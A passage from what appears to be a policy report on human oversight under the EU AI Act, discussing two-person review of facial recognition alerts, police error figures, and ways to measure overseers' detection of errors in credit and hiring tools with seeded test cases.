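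In that study, one examiner's rating combined with the best algorithm's was more accurate than two examiners' ratings, and the algorithms dated from 2015 to 2017. A second, different algorithm might therefore be a better check on an alert than a second person. It would not satisfy Article 14(5), which requires natural persons, but a deployer could add one to the two human checks.

Showing a reviewer the machine's answer first is very different from combining their ratings afterwards. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard and colleagues (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the same or different. The label didn't make the volunteers worse at telling similar pairs from dissimilar ones, but it shifted their ratings a full step on the scale towards the label.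 Volunteers who saw a "same person" label needed less resemblance to call a pair a match.

The shift was equally large whether the label came from a computer or a person, even though the volunteers said they trusted human judgement less. So under the weak reading of "separately", a second reviewer who sees that a colleague has clicked "confirm" is in much the same position as one who sees only the system's verdict. The volunteers were not trained examiners and nobody faced arrest because of their ratings, so the effect in a control room could be smaller or larger, but its direction is towards the lower rows of the table.

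There is also evidence for letting reviewers talk. In *Unfamiliar face matching* (2015), Dowsett and Burton found in four experiments that pairs working together were more accurate than individuals, and usually performed as well as their better member. A procedure could combine the benefits of independent judgment and discussion by having each reviewer record an answer alone and then discuss the cases on which they disagree. The log would need to keep the original answers, because the two will naturally agree after the discussion.

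### What police figures reveal about reviewers

Police forces that use live facial recognition usually publish false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported a rate of 0.0003%, which corresponds to ten people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force's later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gave a figure of 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year. British and Australian police are not subject to the AI Act, but their figures indicate what reviewers under Article 14(5) would face.

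An error rate per face scanned measures the software and the size of the crowd. Reviewers never see the millions of faces that trigger no alert, so their error rate should be calculated per alert. In a five-month trial in Western Australia, nine of 292 alerts were wrong. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) reports this as 0.00065% of faces and 3.08% of alerts. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

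A trial at London railway stations shows how far the two measures can differ. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false. The error rate was therefore 0.0003% per face, the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but 100% per alert. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the trial later passed 500,000 faces, still with only one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

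Western Australia's police commissioner said that each of the nine false alerts led to an interaction with the person flagged, though not to an arrest or a complaint, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face recognition, adds that a person reviewed each alert. If both accounts are right, and the nine include every false alert the software produced, human review stopped none of them before an officer approached someone.

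Nine cases are too few to show that the reviewers were useless. A process that caught one false alert in four would still miss nine in a row about one time in 13. The police may also have left out false alerts that reviewers rejected straight away, in which case the nine include only the review's failures. The published totals can't be used to calculate a detection rate because they don't separate the false alerts that reviewers caught from those they missed.

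Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged ten people, of whom officers spoke to six and did not stop four. These figures have a similar gap, because the officers may have recognised the four mistakes or may have lost the people in the crowd. The BBC also reported that eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, which is fair, and is a reason to test reviewers on many more cases.

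More serious harm has come from searches after the event, in which investigators run a picture from a crime scene against a database. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating candidate matches as probable cause when they were only leads (McConvey, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, 2026). In November 2026, Britain's police inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that officers relied too heavily on the results in a small number of cases (Bot Mutiny, *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS*, 2026). Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

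Two reviewers would help only partly with such failures, because their errors would be correlated. A blurred picture misleads both, and colleagues with the same training are likely to share the belief that a match proves identity. Checking where the suspect was at the time of the crime is a better second test than another look at the same picture, because an alibi doesn't depend on image quality.

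### The exemption for police and border authorities

The second half of Article 14(5) lifts the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law "considers" it disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are among the main users of the technology, so the exemption could remove much of the rule's coverage.

Staff burden is a weak argument for waiving the two-person rule, at least for live cameras. The Western Australian police received 292 alerts over 100 deployments, so a second reviewer would have checked about three matches per deployment. Delay is a better argument, since a suspect may be gone before two people have agreed. The best argument may be the loss of true matches. At the Western Australian trial's false-alert rate, 31 of 1,000 alerts would be false. With the reviewers from the table, moving from one reviewer to two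 independent ones would reduce false confirmations from about six to one but raise lost true matches from about 97 to 184. The police would lose more than 17 additional true matches for each false confirmation they avoided.

Making the reviewers more or less independent doesn't change that ratio, because correlation reduces the false confirmations prevented and the true matches lost by the same factor of 1 − *r*. The ratio does change with the share of alerts that are false. If half of them were, the same two reviewers would prevent 80 false confirmations per 1,000 alerts and lose 45 true matches. Whether the rule is disproportionate depends on the system and on how much worse it is to arrest the wrong person than to miss a true match. A blanket exemption for all police use would not account for those differences.

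As of December 2026, no clear example has emerged of a member state using the exemption, though Sweden has already passed a law on real-time identification by the police. The Act bans this in public places with three exceptions (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red lines under the EU AI Act*), and states that want to use the exceptions need a national law. Sweden's *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) covers the police and the Security Service. It took effect on 1 July 2026 and requires a permit from a prosecutor or court, according to Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*.

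The government's draft of that law, in Regeringen's *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), required a permit to name the person sought, the purpose, the time and the area, and limited it to a month. In an emergency, the police could start without a permit and apply for one within 24 hours. None of the draft's 18 sections dealt with how many people must check a match, either to require two or to exempt the police from the two-person rule.

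A law that doesn't mention the two-person rule probably leaves it in place. The exemption depends on a law that "considers" the rule disproportionate, and it is hard to see how a law could do that without mentioning the rule. A state that wants the exemption still has time to legislate for it before the rule starts to apply on 2 December 2027.

Other national plans also concentrate on permits. Regeringen's *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025) proposes a Swedish permit procedure for searches after the event, to start on 1 January 2027, and the Finnish draft bill covers the same procedure. A permit controls who may be searched for, but it does not establish that the person on the screen is the person named in the permit, which is the two reviewers' job.

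The two safeguards also differ in scope. Under Article 26(10), police need no permit to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the offence. The Finnish draft gives the example of comparing faces from a surveillance camera with police databases. Article 14(5) has no such exception, so without an exemption two people would still have to confirm the result. Even with an exemption, the European Commission's text of Article 26(10) forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of an after-the-event search. They need some further basis for the decision, but the rule doesn't set a number of reviewers.

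### Indicators that would complete the rule

A technical standard could supply some of what Article 14(5) leaves out. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, devotes clause 5.8 to remote biometric identification. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body, lists five subclauses:

- technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs
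- the review process and interface requirements
- mechanisms for the independence of manual reviewers
- documentation requirements
- competency requirements for manual reviewers

Independence and competence, which determine how much a second person adds, each have their own subclause. The heading on independence suggests that the drafters lean towards the strong reading of "separately". But the headings contain no figures, and the requirement for an independence "mechanism" could still be a yes-or-no condition, like the stop-button requirement.

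Three indicators would make the protection measurable. The simplest is the share of matches reviewed blind, meaning that each reviewer records an answer before seeing the other's. Software can easily enforce this, so a target close to 100% is realistic. Hiding the system's own verdict is harder, because the alert itself shows that the system found a match. In the Western Australian trial, a reviewer who confirmed every match would have been right 97% of the time. Mixing in seeded cases, which are test pairs with known answers, would make confirming everything less rewarding.

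Deployers can also use seeded pairs to calculate the correlation between reviewers' errors, the indicator most specific to this rule. Both reviewers judge the same false matches alone, and the deployer compares how often both are wrong with how often each is. The test has to be fairly large. With *q* at 20%, 200 seeded false matches would produce about eight joint errors if the reviewers were independent and about 24 at a correlation of 0.5, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. With 25 pairs, the expected numbers would be one and three, which are too close to tell apart. A force that receives 292 real alerts in five months can't add 200 seeded matches to its live work unnoticed, so it would have to run most of the test in training sessions or pool results with other forces. The seeded pairs should be lookalikes of the kind the software confuses, from all the ethnic groups the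 cameras film.

The last indicator is the number of false confirmations per 1,000 alerts, which comes closest to the harm that the recital describes. If *e* is the share of alerts that are wrong, this number equals 1,000 · *e* · (*q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*)). With *e* at 3.1% and *q* at 20%, it is 1.2 for independent reviewers and 3.7 when the correlation *r* is 0.5. It can fall even as the reviewers get worse if the software improves enough, so it is best read alongside *q* and *r*.

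False confirmations are relatively easy to count on the street, since an officer who asks for identification usually learns within minutes whether the match was right. When a match is wrongly rejected, the wanted person walks on and no one learns of the mistake, so a force can detect these errors only with seeded pairs. A force that published only its false confirmations could achieve a perfect score by rejecting every alert.

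For searches after the event, deployers could include these figures in the annual reports on their use of such systems that Article 26(10) already requires them to send to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. The Article doesn't prescribe any indicators for these reports, so an authority that wants to compare police forces would have to ask all of them for the same ones.

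## Measuring whether an overseer catches errors

Measuring oversight takes more preparation when mistakes can go unnoticed, as they can with credit and hiring tools. A police officer who stops the wrong person usually learns of the mistake within minutes, but a loan officer who approves a wrong credit score may never learn of it, and neither may the applicant. Someone therefore has to decide what a good overseer does, choose measures that reflect it, and find or build cases with a known right answer.

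### What an overseer needs in order to be effective

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives four conditions from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if they have an action available that would avert it (causal power), know about both the risk and the action (epistemic access), can carry the action through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

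A loan officer lacks causal power if the override button doesn't work, or if head office ignores whatever the officer enters. Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the tool is doing and what each intervention would lead to, though the knowledge needn't be perfect. Self-control includes staying attentive, which Sterz and colleagues illustrate with someone who monitors a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An overseer lacks fitting intentions if they don't care, have a conflicting interest or mean harm, like a racist who overrides a university's admission system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

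These conditions are not yet indicators. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of control. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and read Article 14(1) as requiring a minimum level, but they do not specify that minimum.

An assessor could check the four conditions one by one, or measure how many errors the overseer corrects, which depends on all four. The second approach makes a better headline figure, and the conditions can then help the bank explain a bad result. If officers miss an error in the daily queue but catch the same error in a quiet room with unlimited time, they know enough but lack time or attention. If they miss it in both settings, the training or the screen design is a more likely cause. Separate figures for errors that harm different groups would expose the racist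 overseer, whose overall figure might look acceptable. Bad intentions are hard to prevent through design, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where participants from law, psychology, philosophy and computing set out to establish "a science of human oversight" (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*).

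The main change is that Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Union's data protection supervisor similarly interprets effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). A department of capable and motivated reviewers would fail this test if as many wrong scores took effect as before.

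The framework also distinguishes three forms of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy also requires the person to leave good outputs unchanged, and at its best the person and the system together outperform either alone. A bank that sets a target should state which form it means, since a quick handover doesn't show that anyone can spot a wrong score.

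Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a loan officer checks individual scores. In the systemic layer, an analyst looks for patterns across thousands of scores. In a third layer, a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Some errors, such as slightly low scores for all self-employed applicants, can't be detected from any single file, so they shouldn't count as the loan officer's misses. The analyst needs a separate test, with an error pattern planted across many files instead of an error in one case. An experiment with physicians, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, supports this division of labour. It suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions at scale.

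### Detection rate, false-override rate and override rate

For the real-time layer, two rates describe what an overseer does to the system's outputs:

*d* = wrong outputs the overseer corrects ÷ all wrong outputs

*f* = right outputs the overseer wrongly changes ÷ all right outputs

If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong before review, and overseers who change a wrong output always get it right, the share of all outputs they change is:

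override rate = *e* · *d* + (1 − *e*) · *f*

The override rate is popular because a deployer can calculate it from its records without knowing which outputs were wrong, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether the overseer overrode the right ones. The table compares two overseers who each review 10,000 outputs from a tool that gets 4% of them wrong.

| | No review | Overseer A | Overseer B |
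|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate *d* | – | 87% | 0% |
| False-override rate *f* | – | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 348 | 0 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 0 | 48 | 394 |
| Override rate | 0% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Wrong results after review | 400 | 100 | 794 |

Overseer A removes three-quarters of the wrong results, while Overseer B corrects none and nearly doubles their number. Yet both override about 4% of outputs, which happens to equal the tool's error share and so looks right. The override rate therefore can't serve as a target, but it can still serve as an alarm, because a sudden fall to zero after a software update is worth investigating.

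By the same arithmetic, when every wrong result counts equally, review is worth having only if *e* · *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) · *f*. If 4% of outputs are wrong, *d* must be more than 24 times *f*. An officer who catches half of all errors therefore adds more errors than they remove if they turn more than about 2.1% of the correct scores into wrong ones.

In real work, *f* takes much less checking to measure than *d*. A second person can re-examine every override, which for Overseer A means 396 files, and count the mistaken ones. The 52 errors that Overseer A missed are among 9,604 accepted files, and a random sample of 500 of those would contain only about three. Estimating *d* from ordinary cases therefore means checking a very large number of files, which is the practical reason for planting errors.

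### Sensitivity and threshold

An overseer can raise the detection rate either by getting better at telling wrong outputs from right ones or by becoming more suspicious of everything. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to separate the two.

The theory assumes that each case gives the overseer some amount of evidence that the output is wrong. Wrong outputs tend to give more evidence than right ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups as the overseer perceives them. The overseer changes an output when the evidence passes a threshold.

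If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, both quantities can be calculated from *d* and *f*. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which applies the theory to people who judge whether images show a hazard, gives the usual formula for sensitivity. Psychologists write it as *d′*, which is a different quantity from the detection rate *d*:

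*d′* = z(*d*) − z(*f*)

A common measure of the threshold is *c* = −½ · [z(*d*) + z(*f*)], which rises as the overseer demands more evidence. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Overseer A has a sensitivity of 1.13 + 2.58 = 3.7, which is very high, and a threshold of 0.72. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no z value, so researchers replace them with 0.5/*n* and (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. With this correction and *n* = 400 errors, Overseer B's sensitivity is about −1.3. Zero would mean changing right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so the negative value means Overseer B changes right outputs at a higher rate than wrong ones.

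Two loan officers with the same sensitivity of 2 can have very different detection rates. One who is cautious about overriding catches 50% of errors and wrongly overrides 2.3% of correct scores, while one who is quick to override catches 84% and wrongly overrides 16%. Both tell wrong scores from correct ones equally well, but a manager who looks only at detection would promote the second. Practice on typical errors may improve sensitivity, while an instruction to be more sceptical only moves the threshold for overriding. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers on planted errors, makes the same point about a single accuracy score, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) extends the criticism to rates of agreement with the AI.

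The appendix to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. For an officer with a sensitivity of 2 and a tool that is wrong 4% of the time, the best detection rate is only about 28% if missing an error and wrongly overriding a correct score are equally bad. Above that rate, the officer would wrongly override more additional correct scores than the additional errors caught. If missing an error is ten times as bad, the best detection rate rises to about 71%, and the officer wrongly overrides 7.5% of correct scores. A low detection rate can therefore be sensible for someone who can't see the errors clearly. If a bank simply orders such a person to catch more errors, it will get more overrides and possibly worse decisions.

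### Time, stop drills and overrides that stand

Detecting an error achieves little if the overseer acts too late. Deployers should measure the time from the alert, or from when the wrong output appears, until the intervention takes effect, and compare it with the time left before harm occurs. The share of interventions completed in time is a better indicator than the average time taken. Suppose a hiring tool sends out rejections an hour after it ranks the applicants. Even if recruiters correct a ranking in 40 minutes on average, a fifth of the corrections may take more than an hour and come after the rejections have gone out.

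The time an officer spends on each file can show that they didn't read it, but not that they did. An officer who approves a 12-page application in four seconds hasn't read it, but one who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else.

A stop function needs unannounced drills, in which someone triggers a stop, records whether the system reaches a safe state and how long that takes, and checks what happens to the work in progress. With a credit tool, the main difficulty is probably the half-processed applications, which officers must then score by hand. Drills are weak statistical evidence, since four successes in a year are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a procedure that fails up to 53% of the time. They mainly reveal gross faults, such as a night shift that doesn't know who may press the stop button. The provider still has to test the mechanism itself many more times.

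Correct overrides also have to remain in place. If an officer corrects 87% of errors but managers reverse half of those corrections, only 43.5% of the errors stay corrected. But a target of upholding 100% of overrides would be wrong, because managers should reverse bad ones. The bank should count separately how many right overrides managers uphold and how many wrong ones they reverse, which again requires cases with a known answer.

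### What logs can prove

Logs supply the timings and the overrides, but they often fall short as proof of oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) explains why. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a human could have intervened before a decision took effect. A bare log records that an action occurred, when it occurred and whether the system permitted it. It doesn't record who had the authority to stop the action at that moment or how long they had to use it, and the answer depends on both. Protecting the log against tampering doesn't add this missing information.

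Janssen proposes recording the missing facts and linking them to the event. For a credit decision, the log would need to show what the officer saw, whether the officer could override alone at that moment, when the file opened and when the decision became final. Janssen considers this necessary but accepts that a review can be incompetent even when its log is complete. The report also describes an experiment in which expert panels would try to answer such questions from different kinds of log, but it has no results yet. The argument doesn't depend much on those results, because nobody can recover a fact from a log that omits it.

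Even an excellent log can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because it doesn't record which outputs were wrong. Test results make the log stronger evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could then base their opinions on test results as well as time stamps.

### A test with seeded cases

A seeded test starts with a definition of error. For a credit tool, the bank might count a score as wrong if it rests on a false input, ignores a document in the file or breaks the bank's own lending rules. Two experienced underwriters then assess each candidate case without seeing the tool's score, and the bank keeps only the cases they agree on.

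The planted errors should resemble the tool's real errors, which can be found in complaints, corrected scores and the provider's test reports. If most real errors come from misread payslips, a test full of absurd scores will overstate how well officers catch errors. The set should also contain files with correct scores. Otherwise, an officer who learns to recognise test files could get full marks by rejecting them all.

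Next, the bank hides the test cases in normal work. They arrive at irregular intervals, through the same queue and in the same format as real ones. Staff know that testing takes place but not which cases are tests. The software must intercept the decision before it has any effect, so that no letter goes out and no fictitious person enters a credit register. AESIA's forced errors run in a separate test environment instead. That is safer, but officers who know they are in a test probably look harder than they would in normal work.

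Scoring needs at least three categories, because an officer may accept a wrong score, replace it with the right one, or notice a problem but replace it with another wrong score. Only the second outcome counts towards *d*. The third suggests that the officer can detect errors but lacks the information or skill to correct them, which calls for different training.

How many cases the bank needs depends on the precision it wants. To estimate a rate near *p* within a margin *m* at 95% confidence, the usual approximation is:

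*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

For a detection rate near 80% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 seeded errors, not counting the correctly scored files. The next table shows how the uncertainty around an observed rate of 80% changes with the size of the test. It uses Wilson's method, which works better for small samples.

| Seeded errors | Corrected | 95% interval for *d* |
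|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 250 | 200 | 75–84% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77–82% |

A bank that reports an 80% catch rate from 20 cases can't rule out that its officers miss four errors in ten. The report should therefore include the confidence interval, the tool's version, the kinds of error planted and the time officers had for each file.

A smaller test is enough if the question is only whether overseers miss fewer than a given share of errors. If the true miss rate were 5%, the probability of catching 59 seeded errors in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Catching all 59 therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. However, good overseers often fail this test. Someone who misses only 2% of errors has a 30% chance of catching all 59. Allowing one miss makes good overseers more likely to pass, but the test then needs 93 errors.

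These numbers are for the whole department. If ten officers share 250 seeded errors, each gets 25. An officer who catches 20 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 61% to 91%, so a ranking of officers based on these results would mostly reflect chance.

Seeding also affects the catch rate it is meant to measure, because it makes errors more common. A bank that spreads 246 planted errors over a year's 10,000 real applications raises the share of wrong scores in the queue from 4% to 6.3%, which is tolerable. If the bank planted them all in one month, they would make up nearly a quarter of that month's files, and officers would soon treat every file as suspect. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Re-examining a small random sample of accepted files may reveal other kinds, though it won't give a precise rate.

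Any of these rates becomes less trustworthy once a bank publishes it or ties bonuses to it. An override quota is the easiest to game, because an officer can meet it with small score changes that don't affect the decision. Sterz and colleagues mention people who override outputs just to feel needed, and overseers who let doubtful outputs pass because they must file a report on every override. Gaube and colleagues also point to productivity targets that reward fast acceptance. Seeded tests are harder to game, but a manager can plant obvious errors, reveal when the test begins or send the cases to the best officer, and a provider can do much the same in a trial before sale. Someone outside the department should therefore choose the cases, and the bank should publish *f* beside *d*, with some measure of difficulty, such as how often people catch the same errors without the tool.

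### The precedent at airport X-ray machines

Airports have used this method for years. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, or shows a complete image of a bag that contains one, and records whether the screener reacts. The version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) in force in January 2020 calls this threat image projection and regulates it closely.

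The screener must get no hint that a false image is coming. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals the projected threat. If a screener raises an alarm when no image was projected, a message tells them so, and they know to treat the bag as real. The threats must appear at varying positions in the bag. Where the system shows complete false bags, a screener should not see the same one again within 12 months. Each screener logs in with a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months. A national authority monitors whether the images are realistic and up to date.

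The chapter on training covers how airports use the results. In the copy of the European Commission's regulation that the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, projected images are one of two ways to provide recurrent training. An airport that chooses them needs a library of at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles, and the screener must spend at least a third of working hours on the equipment. The alternative is six hours of classroom or computer training and testing every six months. Either way, the employer must evaluate each screener every six months, share the result with the screener and use it to direct further training. Screeners must also pass a standardised image test when they first qualify and at recertification, which is required at least every three years. Those who fail to recertify lose their security entitlements.

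The European Commission's regulation is still in force, in a version consolidated on 22 March 2026. ERA's *EU adopts new aviation security Regulation* reports that an amendment strengthened the training and certification of X-ray operators, with some provisions applying from January 2026, so the training figures may have changed. The recitals of the latest amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), list subjects such as access control, airport supplies and detection dogs, but do not mention projected images.

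The public rules on projected images contain no detection rate that screeners must reach. They refer to a separate Commission decision for further requirements, and the regulation provides for classified information that authorities share with equipment manufacturers only on a need-to-know basis. Smugglers could use a published pass mark to estimate their odds of getting caught. That reason for secrecy hardly applies to a credit tool, where the people most interested in the rate are the applicants.

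The precedent therefore supports the method more than it supports publishing a target level. EU law already accepts covert tests that use planted errors and give a result for each human overseer. It also prescribes the size of an image library and the interval between evaluations, so a legislator can specify a test in some detail without publishing a pass mark. Airport screening is an easier case in one respect, however, because everyone agrees that the test image shows a gun.

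### Disputed answers, small deployers and monitored staff

In lending, outcomes don't reliably show which scores were wrong. If the tool correctly gives each of 100 borrowers a 5% risk of default, about five will still default. Applicants the bank refuses never get the chance to repay, so loan records can't show which refusals were wrong. The seeded test therefore defines error by faulty inputs and broken rules. It measures whether officers catch mistakes in how the tool reached a score, not whether the lending policy is sound.

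Hiring is harder because people disagree about what a fair ranking is. Langer, Baum and Schlicker also apply signal detection theory to unfair outputs, but they acknowledge that someone must first choose a standard of unfairness. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (Jakob, 2026) describes how psychologists already use the theory to separate an observer's ability to recognise discrimination from other influences on the observer's judgement. A detection rate for unfair rankings is therefore possible, but it always depends on the chosen standard, and an employer could raise the rate by choosing a lenient one.

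Some errors in hiring are clear under any standard. A tool may overlook a required licence that the CV plainly lists, or give different scores to two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. A recruiter can catch the second error only by seeing both files, since neither score looks wrong alone. For less clear-cut errors, an employer can ask several experts to judge each potential test case independently and keep the cases on which they agree. It should then report how many cases it dropped. If the experts agreed on 60 cases out of 100, the detection rate doesn't cover the other 40, which may be the ones that end up in court.

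Role conflicts also complicate the scoring. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must correct unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. When the only way to fix an unfair ranking is to invite additional people who look weaker on paper, the manager may recognise the problem and leave it alone. A test with seeded errors would record a miss, even though the manager noticed the error and left it uncorrected because the job description sets conflicting goals.

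Testing adds proportionally more work for small deployers. At ten minutes per file, reviewing 246 seeded errors takes 41 hours, plus the time to build them. This adds about 2.5% to the workload of a bank that reviews 10,000 applications a year. For a firm that uses a hiring tool and sees 300 applicants a year, it would add 82%, enough for the recruiters to notice. Small deployers could share a set of cases and pool their results, or rely on the provider's trial and check only that they reproduce its conditions, such as ten minutes per file and the same training. Pooling gives a figure for a typical user of the tool, which could mask careless reviewing at a single firm.

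Seeded tests are also a form of employee monitoring. The results are personal data when they identify an officer, and in many member states employee representatives have a say in such monitoring. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make people more attentive in some cases and more stressed in others, and an officer who fears a bad mark may override far too often. A bank can reduce the problem by announcing the programme in advance, publishing only department-wide figures and using individual results only for training. The airport rules also allow individual results to count towards recertification, which is easier to justify for staff who screen for bombs.

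### Checklists and empirical tests

Given these difficulties, many assessors will prefer to check documents. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a continuum from simple checklists to empirical tests of whether oversight works. Typical items on a checklist would be that someone has told the overseer about over-reliance, that the overseer is adequately trained and that there is a stop button. An auditor can tick these items in an afternoon, and small firms can prepare for them. But ticking them doesn't show that oversight reduces any risk. The list also has no natural end, since one could always add items on skills, shift lengths or working conditions.

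Empirical tests provide the missing evidence. Langer and colleagues have in mind either studies in which people oversee a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect problems and override the right outputs, or experiments that compare two designs. But running these tests requires people trained in psychology or in how humans use computers. The results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat a test after software updates or staff changes.

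Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by adding a test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That trigger seems too weak, because the cases that most need a test may be those that meet every item on the checklist. Overseer B, who corrects nothing, could have a training certificate, full authority and a working stop button. The checklist would then give a clear result, and no test would be added.

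It makes more sense to divide the work by what each duty requires. A checklist suits conditions that are either present or absent, such as the authority to override, the stop function and the storage of logs. The checklist should come first, since there is little point in measuring how many errors officers catch if they aren't allowed to correct them. A test suits capabilities, and whether a deployer needs one should depend on the size of the potential harm. A bank could run a seeded test when it introduces the tool and repeat it after any change that might affect the result, such as a new version or a cut in review time. Between tests, easily collected signals such as the override rate, review times and complaints can show when it is worth repeating the test early.

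Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. A bank can no longer do this if it writes down its definition of error, the number of cases and the pass mark before the first seeded file enters the queue. Setting these in advance also means the bank has to justify the pass mark before it knows how its officers will perform.

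## What overseers achieve in studies

Before a bank requires its loan officers to correct 85% of a credit tool's wrong scores, it needs some idea of whether people can do that. Studies have observed thousands of people working with AI advice, some of it wrong, but few report a detection rate. Most report the accuracy of the person and the system together, or the share of advice that people followed. Some of these figures are enough to calculate limits on the detection rate, and others show which conditions make good oversight more likely.

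### Recruiters and bankers with fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to the credit and hiring tools. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose between applicants. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had spent five minutes adding up numbers and had played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

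In the study reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, with each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third of the professionals decided alone, and another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

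Even when the AI recommended an applicant most strongly, the professionals chose that applicant about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the AI recommended.

| Group | Average result of chosen applicants | Average result of recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|
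| Bankers, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Bankers, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Bankers, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Recruiters, no AI | 59.1 sums solved | – |
| Recruiters, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Recruiters, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The average applicant repaid 108 points and solved 61 sums, so the professionals did about as well as random picks would have. They rejected a lot of advice, but turned down good recommendations along with bad ones. The AI's lead may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers had too few applicants to set some aside to test the models separately.

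Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not German professionals' bias against Italians. The generic AI shifted choices against Italians. Its effect on gender bias is less clear, because the shorter paper describes discrimination against women, while the full report describes a weaker bias against men overall, with a reversal among male professionals.

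In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's researchers conclude that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Their experiment supports this for people whose only help is a warning. It is weaker evidence about overseers whose job is to stop discrimination, because the participants were not trained to look for discriminatory recommendations and, since they were paid for performance, would have earned the most by following the generic AI. The experiment also gives no detection rate, because the researchers did not label individual recommendations as wrong.

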